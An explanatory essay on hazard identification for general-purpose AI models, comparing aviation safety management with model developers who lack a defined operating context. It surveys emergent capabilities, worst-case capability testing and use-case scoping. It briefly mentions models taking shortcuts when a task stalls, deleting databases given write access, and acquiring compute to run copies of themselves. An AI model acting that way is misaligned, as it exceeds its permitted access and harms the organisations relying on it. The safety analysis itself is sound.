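# Hazard identification for general-purpose AI models without a defined operating context

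## How aviation identifies hazards, and what a general-purpose model leaves undefined

Hazard identification is the step in safety work where an organisation finds the conditions that could lead to harm, before it judges how serious each one is and decides what to do about it. Railways, chemical plants, hospitals and airlines use different methods, but most of these methods start from a description of what the system is for, who runs it, where it runs and what it connects to. A general-purpose AI model may write software for one person and answer medical questions for the next, so its developer has to look for hazards without most of that description.

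Aviation is a useful comparison because its regulators have written down the process step by step. For most of the industry's history, safety work began after an accident, when investigators explained the crash and corrective action followed to prevent a repeat. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), now wants operators to find hazards before they cause accidents. In 2015 it issued a rule requiring airlines to run a safety management system (SMS), which is an organisation's formal process for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work. Its 2024 final rule, *Safety Management Systems*, extended the requirement to charter operators, air-tour companies and certain aircraft manufacturers.

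### What counts as a hazard

The regulation in force, eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations), defines a hazard as a condition or object that "could foreseeably cause or contribute to" an incident or aircraft accident. It defines risk as the hazard's possible effect, weighed by severity and likelihood. Both definitions apply to other fields if one replaces "accident" with "harm".

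People often confuse a hazard with its consequence, according to the *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards. For example, a contaminated runway is a hazard, and an aircraft running off the end of it is a possible consequence, which becomes a loss if it happens.

ICAO also gives an example of a condition that is hazardous only in some settings. A fifteen-knot wind blowing straight down the runway improves take-off and landing performance, but the same wind blowing across the runway can make an aircraft hard to control and carry it off the side. No one can decide whether to list a fifteen-knot wind as a hazard without knowing which way the runway points.

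The FAA chose the word "foreseeably" deliberately. It had proposed a definition closer to ICAO's, under which a hazard need only have the "potential to" cause an accident, but dropped it in the 2024 rule. ICAO's test of foreseeability is whether a reasonable person could have expected that kind of event "under the same circumstances", which requires that someone can state the circumstances. Neither the FAA nor ICAO expects a complete list of hazards, but both ask for due diligence over those an operator could reasonably foresee. Operators do miss some hazards, occasionally with fatal results.

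The results go into a hazard register, the maintained record of identified hazards, their assessed risk, their controls and their owners. It can be simple. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the regulation, includes sample worksheets that a small operator could fill in by hand. They have columns for the hazard, its potential consequences, severity and likelihood before and after control, the control, and "substitute risk", meaning any new risk that the control introduces.

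### From a trigger to a list

Section 5.51 of Part 5 contains four triggers. An operator must apply safety risk management, the process that includes hazard identification, when it:

- introduces a new system
- revises an existing system
- develops an operational procedure
- discovers, through its routine monitoring, a new hazard or a control that does not work.

The threshold is low because "system" covers people, software, procedures and facilities as well as machinery. The FAA tells operators that even updating a manual counts as a change. If the update only changes the organisation chart, the operator can describe the change and tick a box to record that it found no hazards.

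Once a trigger applies, the operator must analyse the system. Section 5.53(b) gives five things that the analysis must consider:

1. the system's function and purpose
2. its operating environment
3. an outline of its processes and procedures
4. the personnel, equipment and facilities necessary to operate it
5. its interfaces.

These make up most of what one would call the operating context, meaning the purpose, users, setting, procedures, equipment and interfaces within which people use a system. Section 5.53(c) then requires the operator to maintain processes for identifying hazards "within the context of the system analysis". The operator therefore has to write down a defined starting point before searching for hazards.

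In practice the two steps overlap. The FAA observes that hazards often become evident while people are still discussing how the system works. Its example is a modified cabin door that needs new arming procedures. Listing who must follow those procedures reveals hazards that have little to do with the door, such as an attendant missing the training, a station employee misreading the new instructions, or a supervisor failing to monitor either of them.

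Analysts can also use the description to decide what to leave out. Under the same guidance, someone studying a change to engine inspections need not consider the landing gear unless the change directly affects it. The summary that manufacturers must write of their whole organisation similarly sets the boundaries within which the SMS applies, according to *Part 5 Overview*, a set of FAA slides (Eick, 2024). Makers of self-driving cars set comparable boundaries with an operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions in which the automation should work properly.

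Analyzing a planned system is one of several ways to identify hazards. ICAO divides these methods into reactive and proactive. Reactive methods use investigations of past accidents and incidents. Proactive methods use smaller signals, such as recorded flight data and staff reports, which analysts examine for anything that could lead to an accident. The FAA's guidance instead uses "proactive" for studying a new or revised system beforehand and "reactive" for what the operator finds through monitoring afterwards. A run of fast landings in the flight data would therefore be a proactive finding for ICAO and a reactive one for the FAA. The different labels do little harm, but the timing matters because an airline planning a new service has no flight data from the route. It depends on describing the operation well, and on accident reports and shared data from others who have flown in similar places.

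### An example: a route to a high airport

A hypothetical airline flies one type of twin-engined jet between airports near sea level and wants to open a daily service to a city at 3,600 metres. The FAA gives new routes as an example of a change that triggers the process, so the airline gathers its operations managers, pilots, dispatchers and mechanics to work through the five items.

| Item | What the airline writes down | Register entries that follow |
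|---|---|---|
| Function and purpose | One return flight a day, all year, with a full cabin | Commercial pressure to depart close to the weight limit |
| Operating environment | Thin air; mountains under the departure path; warm afternoons; nearest alternate airport 50 minutes away | Longer take-off run and weaker climb; faster landings, which heat the brakes; few places to divert |
| Processes and procedures | Take-off calculations, engine-failure routing, emergency descent, 45-minute turnaround | The usual descent after a loss of cabin pressure leads towards high ground; brakes may still be hot at the next departure |
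| Personnel, equipment and facilities | Pilots used to low airports; a jet with a standard cabin-pressure warning; ground staff new to the altitude | Pilots misjudge the landing; staff work less accurately in thin air; the warning sounds on a normal approach, because the airport lies above its threshold |
| Interfaces | Contract baggage handlers, local weather office, air traffic control, the airline's own crew rostering | Handlers report the load wrongly; an old temperature reading enters the take-off calculation; rostering assigns pilots who have not taken the high-altitude course |

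Each row produces entries that the others would probably have missed. For example, someone who looked only at the mountain and the aircraft would not find the rostering error. Some hazards also get worse in combination. A full cabin matters more on a warm afternoon, and the airline can notice this because the same description includes both facts.

Here is one entry in full, with the risk rated on ICAO's example scales.

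| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Low air density at the destination on warm afternoons, which lengthens the take-off run and weakens the climb |
| Potential consequences | Overrun after a rejected take-off; collision with high ground after an engine failure |
| Initial risk | Likelihood remote (3), severity catastrophic (A): 3A, intolerable |
| Controls | Dispatchers calculate the maximum weight for every departure from a current temperature reading; flights leave before 10 a.m.; pilots practise an engine failure at this airport in the simulator before flying there |
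| Substitute risk | Early departures cut into crews' overnight rest (separate entry) |
| Residual risk | Likelihood improbable (2), severity catastrophic (A): 2A, tolerable |
| Owner | Director of operations |
| Review | After the first 90 days of flights, and on any change of aircraft, timetable or runway |

The rating combines a number from 1 to 5 for likelihood with a letter from A to E for severity. In ICAO's example table, 3A means the airline must reduce the risk or stop the activity. At 2A it may go ahead, though a manager may have to accept the remaining risk. The controls here lower the likelihood but not the severity, which ICAO describes as easier and more common than lowering the severity.

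These ratings depend on judgement more than their format suggests. ICAO wants severity to reflect the worst foreseeable situation, while the FAA warns operators against assuming the worst possible outcome and prefers a reasonable expert estimate. The FAA's sample table rates an extremely improbable catastrophe as "low" risk, while ICAO's rates it as only "tolerable", one step short of acceptable. Both bodies tell organisations to adapt the tables to their own operations. Still, the airline's managers are judging a specific operation, for which they know the runway, the aircraft, the timetable and roughly how many afternoons a year will be warm.

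### The same five items for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks, and people can build it into many different systems. An AI system is what people use, and it includes the model together with its interface, tools, instructions and safeguards. The model is a little like an engine in an aircraft, except that an engine maker knows the engine will end up on an aircraft.

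Three further terms describe where a model's hazards come from. A capability is something the model is able to do, such as writing the commands that delete a database. A propensity is something it tends to do, whether or not anyone asks for it, such as taking shortcuts when a task stalls. An affordance is something its setting lets it do, such as using a tool, reaching the internet or spending money. In a chat window, where a person reads each command before running it, a model with that capability and that propensity may never cause trouble. If someone connects the same model to a live database with write access, that new affordance could let it destroy a company's records.

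Capabilities add another difficulty because developers do not choose all of them. An emergent capability is one that nobody specifically trained for or predicted, and that people discover after training.

Suppose a developer offers a model through a programming interface. The model runs on the developer's computers, and customers write software that sends it requests and receives its output. The developer starts working through the five items.

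| Item | What the developer can fill in | What it cannot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and purpose | The model takes in text and images and returns text, or a request to use a tool | What each customer wants this for | Not at all |
| Operating environment | Conditions in its own data centres | Where the output takes effect: a pharmacy, a classroom, a trading desk | Not at all |
| Processes and procedures | Its own training, testing, filtering, logging and withdrawal of faulty versions | Whether anyone at the customer checks an output before acting on it | In part |
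| Personnel, equipment and facilities | Engineers, chips, data centres, suppliers | Nothing needed to keep the service running | Completed |
| Interfaces | The format of requests, account checks, usage limits | The databases, tools and people that the customer connects on the other side | In part |

Function and purpose are marked "not at all" because the developer's account of how the model works describes only a mechanism. The developer could truthfully enter "general assistance" as the purpose, but that would rule nothing out. The analyst in the FAA's engine example could ignore the landing gear, whereas an analyst who starts from "general assistance" has no basis for ignoring anything. A usage policy helps somewhat by forbidding certain uses, though the uses it permits remain as open as before.

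ICAO's wind example applies most directly to the environment. If a model gives a wrong drug dose in one of every thousand answers about dosing, the error hardly matters in a tool for novelists. It is a serious hazard in software that prints pharmacy labels, though it may be manageable if a pharmacist checks each label. The developer can measure the error rate, which is the same in every case, but still cannot say whether the error belongs in the register or how high to rank it. Even complete knowledge of its own data centres would not settle this, because any harm to a patient would happen where the model is used.

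The only item the developer can complete is personnel, equipment and facilities, and only on a fairly literal reading. Part 5 refers to what is "necessary for operation of the system". A flight needs pilots, so the airline has to consider their training and experience. A model runs without any particular user, so users count as part of the environment instead, and the developer knows little about them. Completing the item does identify real hazards, such as an outage at a busy time or an employee stealing the model. But most of these come from running a large computing service, and an experienced operations team would probably have found them anyway.

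Calling the equipment category "completed" overstates how much the developer knows about the model. The airline could set a safe take-off weight because the manufacturer had tested the aircraft and published its performance at different altitudes and temperatures. The developer is the model's manufacturer, but it has no comparable data. It learns what the model can do by testing it after training, and the tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test.

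### What happens to a register entry

Suppose the developer opens a hazard register anyway, and its first entry is "the model states a wrong figure in a confident tone." This is a properly stated hazard because it describes a condition that could contribute to harm. The consequences to be listed in the next column range from a spoiled cake to a fatal overdose.

Likelihood is no easier to assess. ICAO suggests asking whether similar events have happened before, whether other equipment of the same type might share the problem, how many people follow the procedures in question, and how much of the operation involves exposure to the hazard. The developer may have fair answers to the first two questions from its own tests and from complaints, but it cannot answer the other two because the procedures and operations belong to its customers. An average across all customers would understate the risk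 in the pharmacy and overstate it in the cookery app.

An undefined operating context also weakens controls and ownership. The airline's director of operations can move a departure to the morning. The entry's owner at the developer can retrain the model, filter its output or forbid some uses by contract, but cannot have a pharmacist check the label before the patient relies on it.

An airline also has an incomplete picture of its operating context, since it does not know its passengers individually or next month's weather. A developer, meanwhile, may know its largest customers well and may learn a good deal from its logs about what people ask for. If it also runs its own chat application, it chooses the tools, instructions and safeguards there and can fill in much more of the table. But logs, like an airline's flight data, become available only once the operation is under way, so they cannot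 replace a description written beforehand.

The triggers in section 5.51 also fit general-purpose models badly. An airline opens its own routes, so the organisation that makes the change also keeps the register. When a developer offers a model through a programming interface, the customer makes such changes. For example, a shop that has used the model to draft letters about refunds may now let it issue the refunds. The shop has revised a system in the regulation's sense and given the model a new affordance, but the requests the developer receives may look much as they did before. Section 5.57 requires an operator that finds a hazard in its operating environment to notify the interfacing parties that could address it, so far as it knows who they are. However, a model developer can write to its account holders but usually has no contact details for the people they serve.

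## Whether hazards can be fully listed when uses are open-ended

A developer that cannot describe one operating context might try to describe all of them and list the hazards in each. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, put the test for any such list as two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, how do you know? Common methods of hazard analysis cannot answer them, according to Ladkin, even for an ordinary industrial system. For a general-purpose model, there is an argument that the answer to the first question must be no:

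1. A condition is hazardous only in combination with some environment.
2. A complete list of hazards therefore needs a closed description of the environments, meaning one that leaves none out.
3. A general-purpose model's environments are not closed.

Each premise is roughly right, but each has exceptions, and these determine how much of a list a developer can actually have.

### Does every hazard depend on its environment?

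ICAO's wind example illustrates the first premise, which safety engineers have built into their definitions. The *STPA Handbook* is a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions".

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

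The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same reasoning to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

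Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example because a model cannot determine whether the subject consented.

Some capabilities are also dangerous almost anywhere. A model that could break into most computer networks unaided could do harm wherever there is a network and someone willing to misuse the model, and both are easy to find. McDermid and colleagues would not call such a capability a hazard. They point out that a model able to acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself might do so to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer. Strictly speaking they are right, but when the dangerous environment is this common, a developer gains little by waiting for a description of it.

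Under the "worst-case" wording of the handbook's definition, an analyst can call a condition a hazard after finding one environment in which it leads to a loss, without listing every environment. This works well for a nuclear plant, where nobody wants any release of radioactive material, but it counts too many conditions as hazards for a general-purpose model, because nearly every ability causes harm in some environment. For example, a model that summarises documents could omit a drug allergy when summarising a patient's notes.

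The handbook avoids this problem for aircraft by requiring that a hazard be a state the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly. Similarly, a model writing a persuasive email can lead to a loss, but that does not make every such email a hazard. To decide which emails to prevent, the developer needs to know who is writing to whom and why.

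### Does a list need a closed description?

Ladkin (2016) believes that analysts can achieve a limited kind of completeness. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin recommended listing every object in the system, with its properties and its relations to the others. The analysts then work through every hazard they can express in the vocabulary of that list, and finally ask what the vocabulary leaves out.

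Suppose someone does this for software that prints pharmacy labels. The objects include a prescription, a label, a pharmacist and a patient, and one property of a label is its dose. The hazard "the label shows a different dose from the prescription" follows almost automatically, but "the patient cannot read the label" appears only if someone thought to include the patient's eyesight or language.

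Rae (2016), replying in the same discussion, objected that the more people work to make a model of the world analysable, the less it resembles the world, and the more likely the real safety problems are to lie outside the analysis. Rae also wanted evidence that companies using the method build better systems, beyond examples that its advocates had chosen and interpreted.

The two positions are compatible, because Ladkin's method can produce a complete list of hazards for the system as described, and Rae objects to the description. But the objection is more serious for a general-purpose model, because its developer has little to put in the description.

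Car engineers have met a milder version of this problem. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, allows a supplier to analyse a "safety element out of context", a component whose final use is not yet settled. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor, found this difficult in practice. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with either one motor or two. Covering these four arrangements was more complex than analysing a single actual design, even though all four were for cars.

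Analysts can get around the second premise by listing losses instead of hazards. In the handbook's method, they start with the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable and leave out causes at this stage. Examples include loss of life or injury, loss of sensitive information and environmental loss. A developer could list these without knowing any customers, so the premise holds for hazards but not for losses.

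### Can a developer close the environments?

The third premise describes how companies now sell models, and they could change that. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that businesses adapt and reuse the same model across many sectors. This blurs the line between those who produce a system and those who use it. The review found no standard way for an organisation setting the scope of an assessment to list its dependencies or say who is responsible for each interface.

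A provider can reduce the number of environments in which a model is used by restricting access, for example by offering it only to hospitals it has vetted, switching off tools, or blocking languages it has not tested. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has called for assessments to start from bounded domains of this kind. But each restriction also excludes customers, and a provider that applied enough of them would no longer be selling a general-purpose product. Restrictions also work poorly against people who lie about their purpose, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can enforce very few restrictions.

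Suppose, then, that a developer leaves access open and tries to cover everything. It divides the model's uses into 20 domains, such as medicine and law, along with 8 types of user, 15 sets of tools and 10 languages. These numbers are invented, but they are not extravagant:

20 × 8 × 15 × 10 = 24,000 combinations

At one hour per combination and 2,000 working hours in a year, the analysis would take 12 person-years. A large company could staff that, and could reduce the work by grouping similar combinations. But each new dimension multiplies the total. If the developer also distinguished five levels of autonomy, from suggesting an action to taking it without approval, the analysis would take 60 person-years. An hour is also very little time, given how many people the airline gathered to examine one route.

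The possibility of missing a hazard is a bigger problem than the time needed to check all 24,000 combinations. The combinations include only domains, users, tools and languages that somebody had already thought of. If the developer overlooked a twenty-first domain, spending more time on the other 20 would not reveal it.

### Abilities found after training

The second argument against a complete list is that emergent capabilities leave even the model's own functions partly unknown.

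*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. No one could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers at smaller sizes, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

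The paper also describes a case in which experts misread a failure. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change. Wei and colleagues also wrote that people probably do not know the full range of tasks that language models can perform.

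*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that emergence might be a "mirage" caused by the way researchers score the tests. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If an answer consists of ten pieces of text, and a model gets each piece right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰. As p rises in even steps from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the score goes from under 1% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 100%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden jump.

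Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks they also used a finer measure, based on the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, and found that small models were improving while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose between options. The finer measure also did not allow them to predict how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

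This exchange is now mostly of historical interest, and later work partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. On certain tasks, ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, a limit that scoring does not explain.

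Chance also affects which abilities a model develops. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on small language models of five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting values. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training. The paper also cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely, depending on how training began. A developer that tests one small model may therefore learn little about the next one, even if both are trained by the same method.

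Some abilities can be predicted before a model gains them. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when each formed an internal component that precedes the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The order in which the models formed the component almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. Howe limits the result to small models and to named abilities whose precursors researchers already understand.

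That limit matters more for hazard identification than the question of sudden jumps. All of these researchers studied abilities that already had tests. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer with a sufficiently fine measure of a dangerous ability can track it as it develops. But a developer can't track an ability that nobody has identified, because there is no test for it. The second argument would therefore hold even if every ability improved gradually.

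### Three kinds of completeness

A hazard register may be complete in one sense and incomplete in another, so it helps to separate losses, hazard classes and causal paths. An analyst should at least know which types of hazard the search has covered and which it has not, as Taylor recommended in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of a chemical plant.

| What the list contains | Example from a pharmacy | Can a developer complete it? |
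|---|---|---|
| Losses | A patient dies or is injured | Yes, once stakeholders agree on what to protect |
| Hazard classes | The model states a wrong figure in a confident tone | Only within a stated vocabulary |
| Causal paths | A scan loses a decimal point, the model reads 2.5 mg as 25 mg, and a pharmacist covering two counters misses it | No |

Losses are the easiest to list because there are few of them, although people may disagree about which ones count. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that some work on advanced AI considers only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. That definition leaves out psychological harm from a model that flatters its users. Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask who should decide which losses count. Even an agreed list gives a developer little practical guidance,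 since "loss of life" applies to almost every customer and does not help the developer choose what to test.

Hazard classes are more useful. The *STPA Handbook* suggests starting with no more than seven to ten, partly because reviewers can spot gaps more easily in a short list. A developer can show that it has covered every class on its list, but readers may take this to mean that it has covered every hazard. Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, warn that classifications of AI risk can give a misleading sense of completeness when there is little data behind them. A developer could also make its list complete by adding a class called "the model produces unsafe output". That class would include every case without helping analysts deal with any of them, which is why the handbook tells them not to use the word "unsafe" in their hazards.

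No one can list all the causal paths to an accident, even for an oil refinery. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) observes that the immediate events in an accident are usually unique to it, while deeper causes such as complacency, poor feedback and production pressure recur across many accidents. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) organise their search for hazards around aspects of an AI system, but they also accept that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

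A control can block many paths to harm that nobody has listed. A pharmacist who compares each label with the prescription will catch a wrong dose whether it came from the scanner, the model or a typing error. Such controls make incomplete hazard lists tolerable in much of engineering. They help a model developer less, because the pharmacist works for the developer's customer.

### Assessing the model or the place of use

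If the most useful controls are at the place of use, perhaps the assessment should be there too, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue for misuse. They want to rely mainly on defences located where attackers use a model's output, such as the scanners that already filter phishing emails. They also think red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what attackers can now do. They see no point in testing whether people can misuse a model, because they think the answer is always yes.

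The essay's claim is narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and that studying models makes sense where people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. One of their examples is also dated. In March 2024, they argued that models add little to the danger of biological weapons because the information is already online and the laboratory work is the hard part. Models were much weaker then, and the argument would have to be rechecked for each new one.

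Safety engineers reach a similar position. Feakins and colleagues say that safety management always starts with the system's scope and context, and they criticise AI developers for relying too heavily on tests of a finished model. McDermid and colleagues write that traditional industries may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas attempts to get around a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. They do not conclude that such models are unacceptable, because that depends on the use, which developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out.

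In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. There are also practical reasons to assess the model early. Its developer has to decide whether to release it before most of its uses exist. A flaw in the model may also appear in thousands of products at once, while each customer sees only its own product.

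An early assessment can even say something about uses that nobody has described. *AI as systems, not just models* explains that a model's reported test score is roughly the best score that any system built on it could achieve:

reported score of model m ≈ the maximum score over all systems s built on m

Tests for dangerous capabilities use something close to the handbook's worst-case environment. The testers give the model tools and instructions, and look for the most dangerous system they can build with it. If a well-equipped team cannot get a model to help with a cyberattack, most other people probably cannot either, so the developer learns something about many environments without listing them.

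Testers can try only some of the systems that could be built around a model, so they may underestimate the most it can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluations may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. A model that passes may therefore become dangerous when someone connects it to better software.

Worst-case testing is informative only when a model might pass. It suits abilities such as designing a weapon, which a given model may or may not have. Every model would fail a worst-case test for wrong drug doses, because every model makes some mistakes and the worst possible result is always a death.

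## Defining a boundary for each use

Worst-case tests do not show which of a model's ordinary mistakes matter, so a developer needs some other way to decide. One option is to stop assessing the model as a whole and assess one use at a time. This is use-case scoping, and it has four steps:

1. Name one use.
2. Write down its operating context.
3. Identify the hazards within that context, then assess and control them.
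4. Repeat for the next use.

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. Suppose that visitors type on a shared screen, that many of them are children or read little English, and that the model takes opening hours and path conditions from the attraction's website. An assessor who writes this down will probably notice that the website may be out of date, and that the model could then send a family along a closed cliff path. If the attraction later uses the same model to sort job applications, the assessor has to start again with the applicants, the managers who read the results, and the law on hiring.

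Hazard identification depends on a description of the operating context, and defining a boundary for each use supplies one. However, the results cover only the named uses, and people may use the model in other ways.

### An early case: a model that writes code

OpenAI tried a version of this with Codex, a language model it had trained to write computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, included a short hazard analysis. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues described the method in more detail in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They assumed that people would reach the model through a programming interface or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, and they focused mostly on code writing. This gave them a rough boundary, although it still included every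 kind of program anyone might want to write.

The team tested Codex before looking for hazards. A traditional risk assessment assumes that the analysts already know what the system can do and how it fails, but nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, Codex could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It also failed to write correct code for coordinating several processes that run at once. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

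The analysis searched for hazards under six headings, including applications, alignment with the user's intent, and economic and environmental impacts. It also defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement that affect people's lives. Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The sample register has three entries.

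| Hazard | Initial rating | Examples of controls | Rating after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B: unacceptable | Usage policies, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C: senior managers decide |
| Codex continues faulty code with more faults | 2B: unacceptable | Security scanning, targeted training | 2C: senior managers decide |
| Someone uses Codex to build an aerospace or weapons system | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limits on requests and on helper functions | 3E: acceptable with management review |

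The third entry is the least convincing. The controls supposedly reduce the severity from catastrophic to major, but a limit on requests would not make a finished weapon less deadly. Both ratings also lead to the same decision. The "improbable" rating was based on the finding that Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Coding agents now build whole applications, so an assessor would have to rate the hazard again even if the use had stayed the same. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this, and listed continuous evaluation of the model as the way to check the controls.

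They also recorded the hazard that programmers might cross this boundary by using the code-completion feature for open-ended purposes unrelated to code, which would bring back the problems of a general language model.

### Borrowing the operational design domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that this earlier framework's six headings were too general to lead an analyst to particular hazards, and that it was unclear how to apply the framework to a model with many applications. Khlaaf proposed to fix these problems by borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving.

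In 2018, the US road safety regulator published a framework for testing automated vehicles. It sorts driving conditions into six groups, including physical infrastructure, environmental conditions and zones. An automated car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but unsafe on city streets or in a storm. Its developers can therefore state where the car should work, test it there, and design it to stop or hand over control before it leaves those conditions.

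Road types and weather are of little use for describing a chatbot, so Khlaaf replaced them with five categories. The last column applies these categories to the visitor centre.

| Category | What the assessor considers | Some of Khlaaf's examples | Visitor centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Human health, law, finance | Information for tourists |
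| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds, supervises or supplies data to the system, or is subject to its output | End users, data subjects, data labellers | Visitors, desk staff, whoever updates the website |
| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads | Training data, source code, interfaces | The shared screen, the page of path conditions |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system may treat worse | Age, disability, language | Children, visitors who read little English |
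| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Data, computing, money | Records of visitors' questions |

The assessor first selects an application and a level of detail, such as the design of the system or its daily operation. The assessor then goes through every category and subcategory, including those that seem harmless, and looks for hazards that arise when they interact. For each hazard, the assessor rates the risk and chooses mitigations, which become safety requirements for the system. The assessor rates the hazards again after each round of mitigation, until no undesirable risk remains.

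In one of Khlaaf's worked entries, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier does not properly represent some groups of patients. The trigger is a doctor or patient using the classifier on non-white skin, and the possible effect is that it mistakes a cancer for something benign or misses it. The entry records human health as the domain, the end user as the agent, training data as the vector, race as the protected characteristic and data as the asset. Khlaaf rates it 2B but leaves the mitigations blank. A second entry traces an invalid number through a self-driving car's software until the car accelerates out of control. The third concerns people distressed by labelling hateful material for training.

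The categories make an assessor look in places that a search for model errors would miss, as the entry on data labellers shows. But the first two entries describe systems with a single purpose, so they do not test the method on general-purpose models, which are the reason it is needed. The assessor also still has plenty of work to do within each use. Khlaaf's baseline lists contain 16 user roles, 6 main vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives 12,768 combinations for one application. Most would be empty or repetitive, but the assessor has to check them to find out which. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate likelihood, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

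Khlaaf argues that each intended use needs its own assessment, even when several uses share the same risk, because the risk's source and consequences may differ from one use to another. Khlaaf bases this partly on aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore considers it unproductive to assume that developers must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

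The comparison with aviation only partly supports Khlaaf's conclusion. A regulator certifies an aircraft design once, and many airlines may then fly it on routes not planned at the time. The regulator therefore assesses the design separately from its uses, but only within limits that the manufacturer has tested and every airline must respect, such as a maximum weight and altitude. A developer of a general-purpose model would need to state comparable limits before customers could rely on its assessment in the same way.

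### Who answers the questions

A boundary is useful only if somebody knows what lies inside it. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research point out that a product manager may understand the use but know little about the model, while the reverse may be true of a data scientist. They divide the information into six parts: the general domain, the specific use, its context, the training data, the model and the prompt (the input and instructions people give the model).

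This division lets an organisation reuse some of its work. If tests show that a model occasionally writes false summaries, that finding remains valid when the use changes, and the assessor only has to judge its importance again.

To build a trial version, the researchers took five risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a published catalogue. A panel of five specialists then wrote 14 conditions under which an assessor should consider one of those risks. The researchers turned the conditions into three questionnaires:

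- The project owner completes the first when defining the use.
- A data scientist completes the second when the organisation acquires a model.
- A data scientist completes the third when adapting the model to the use.

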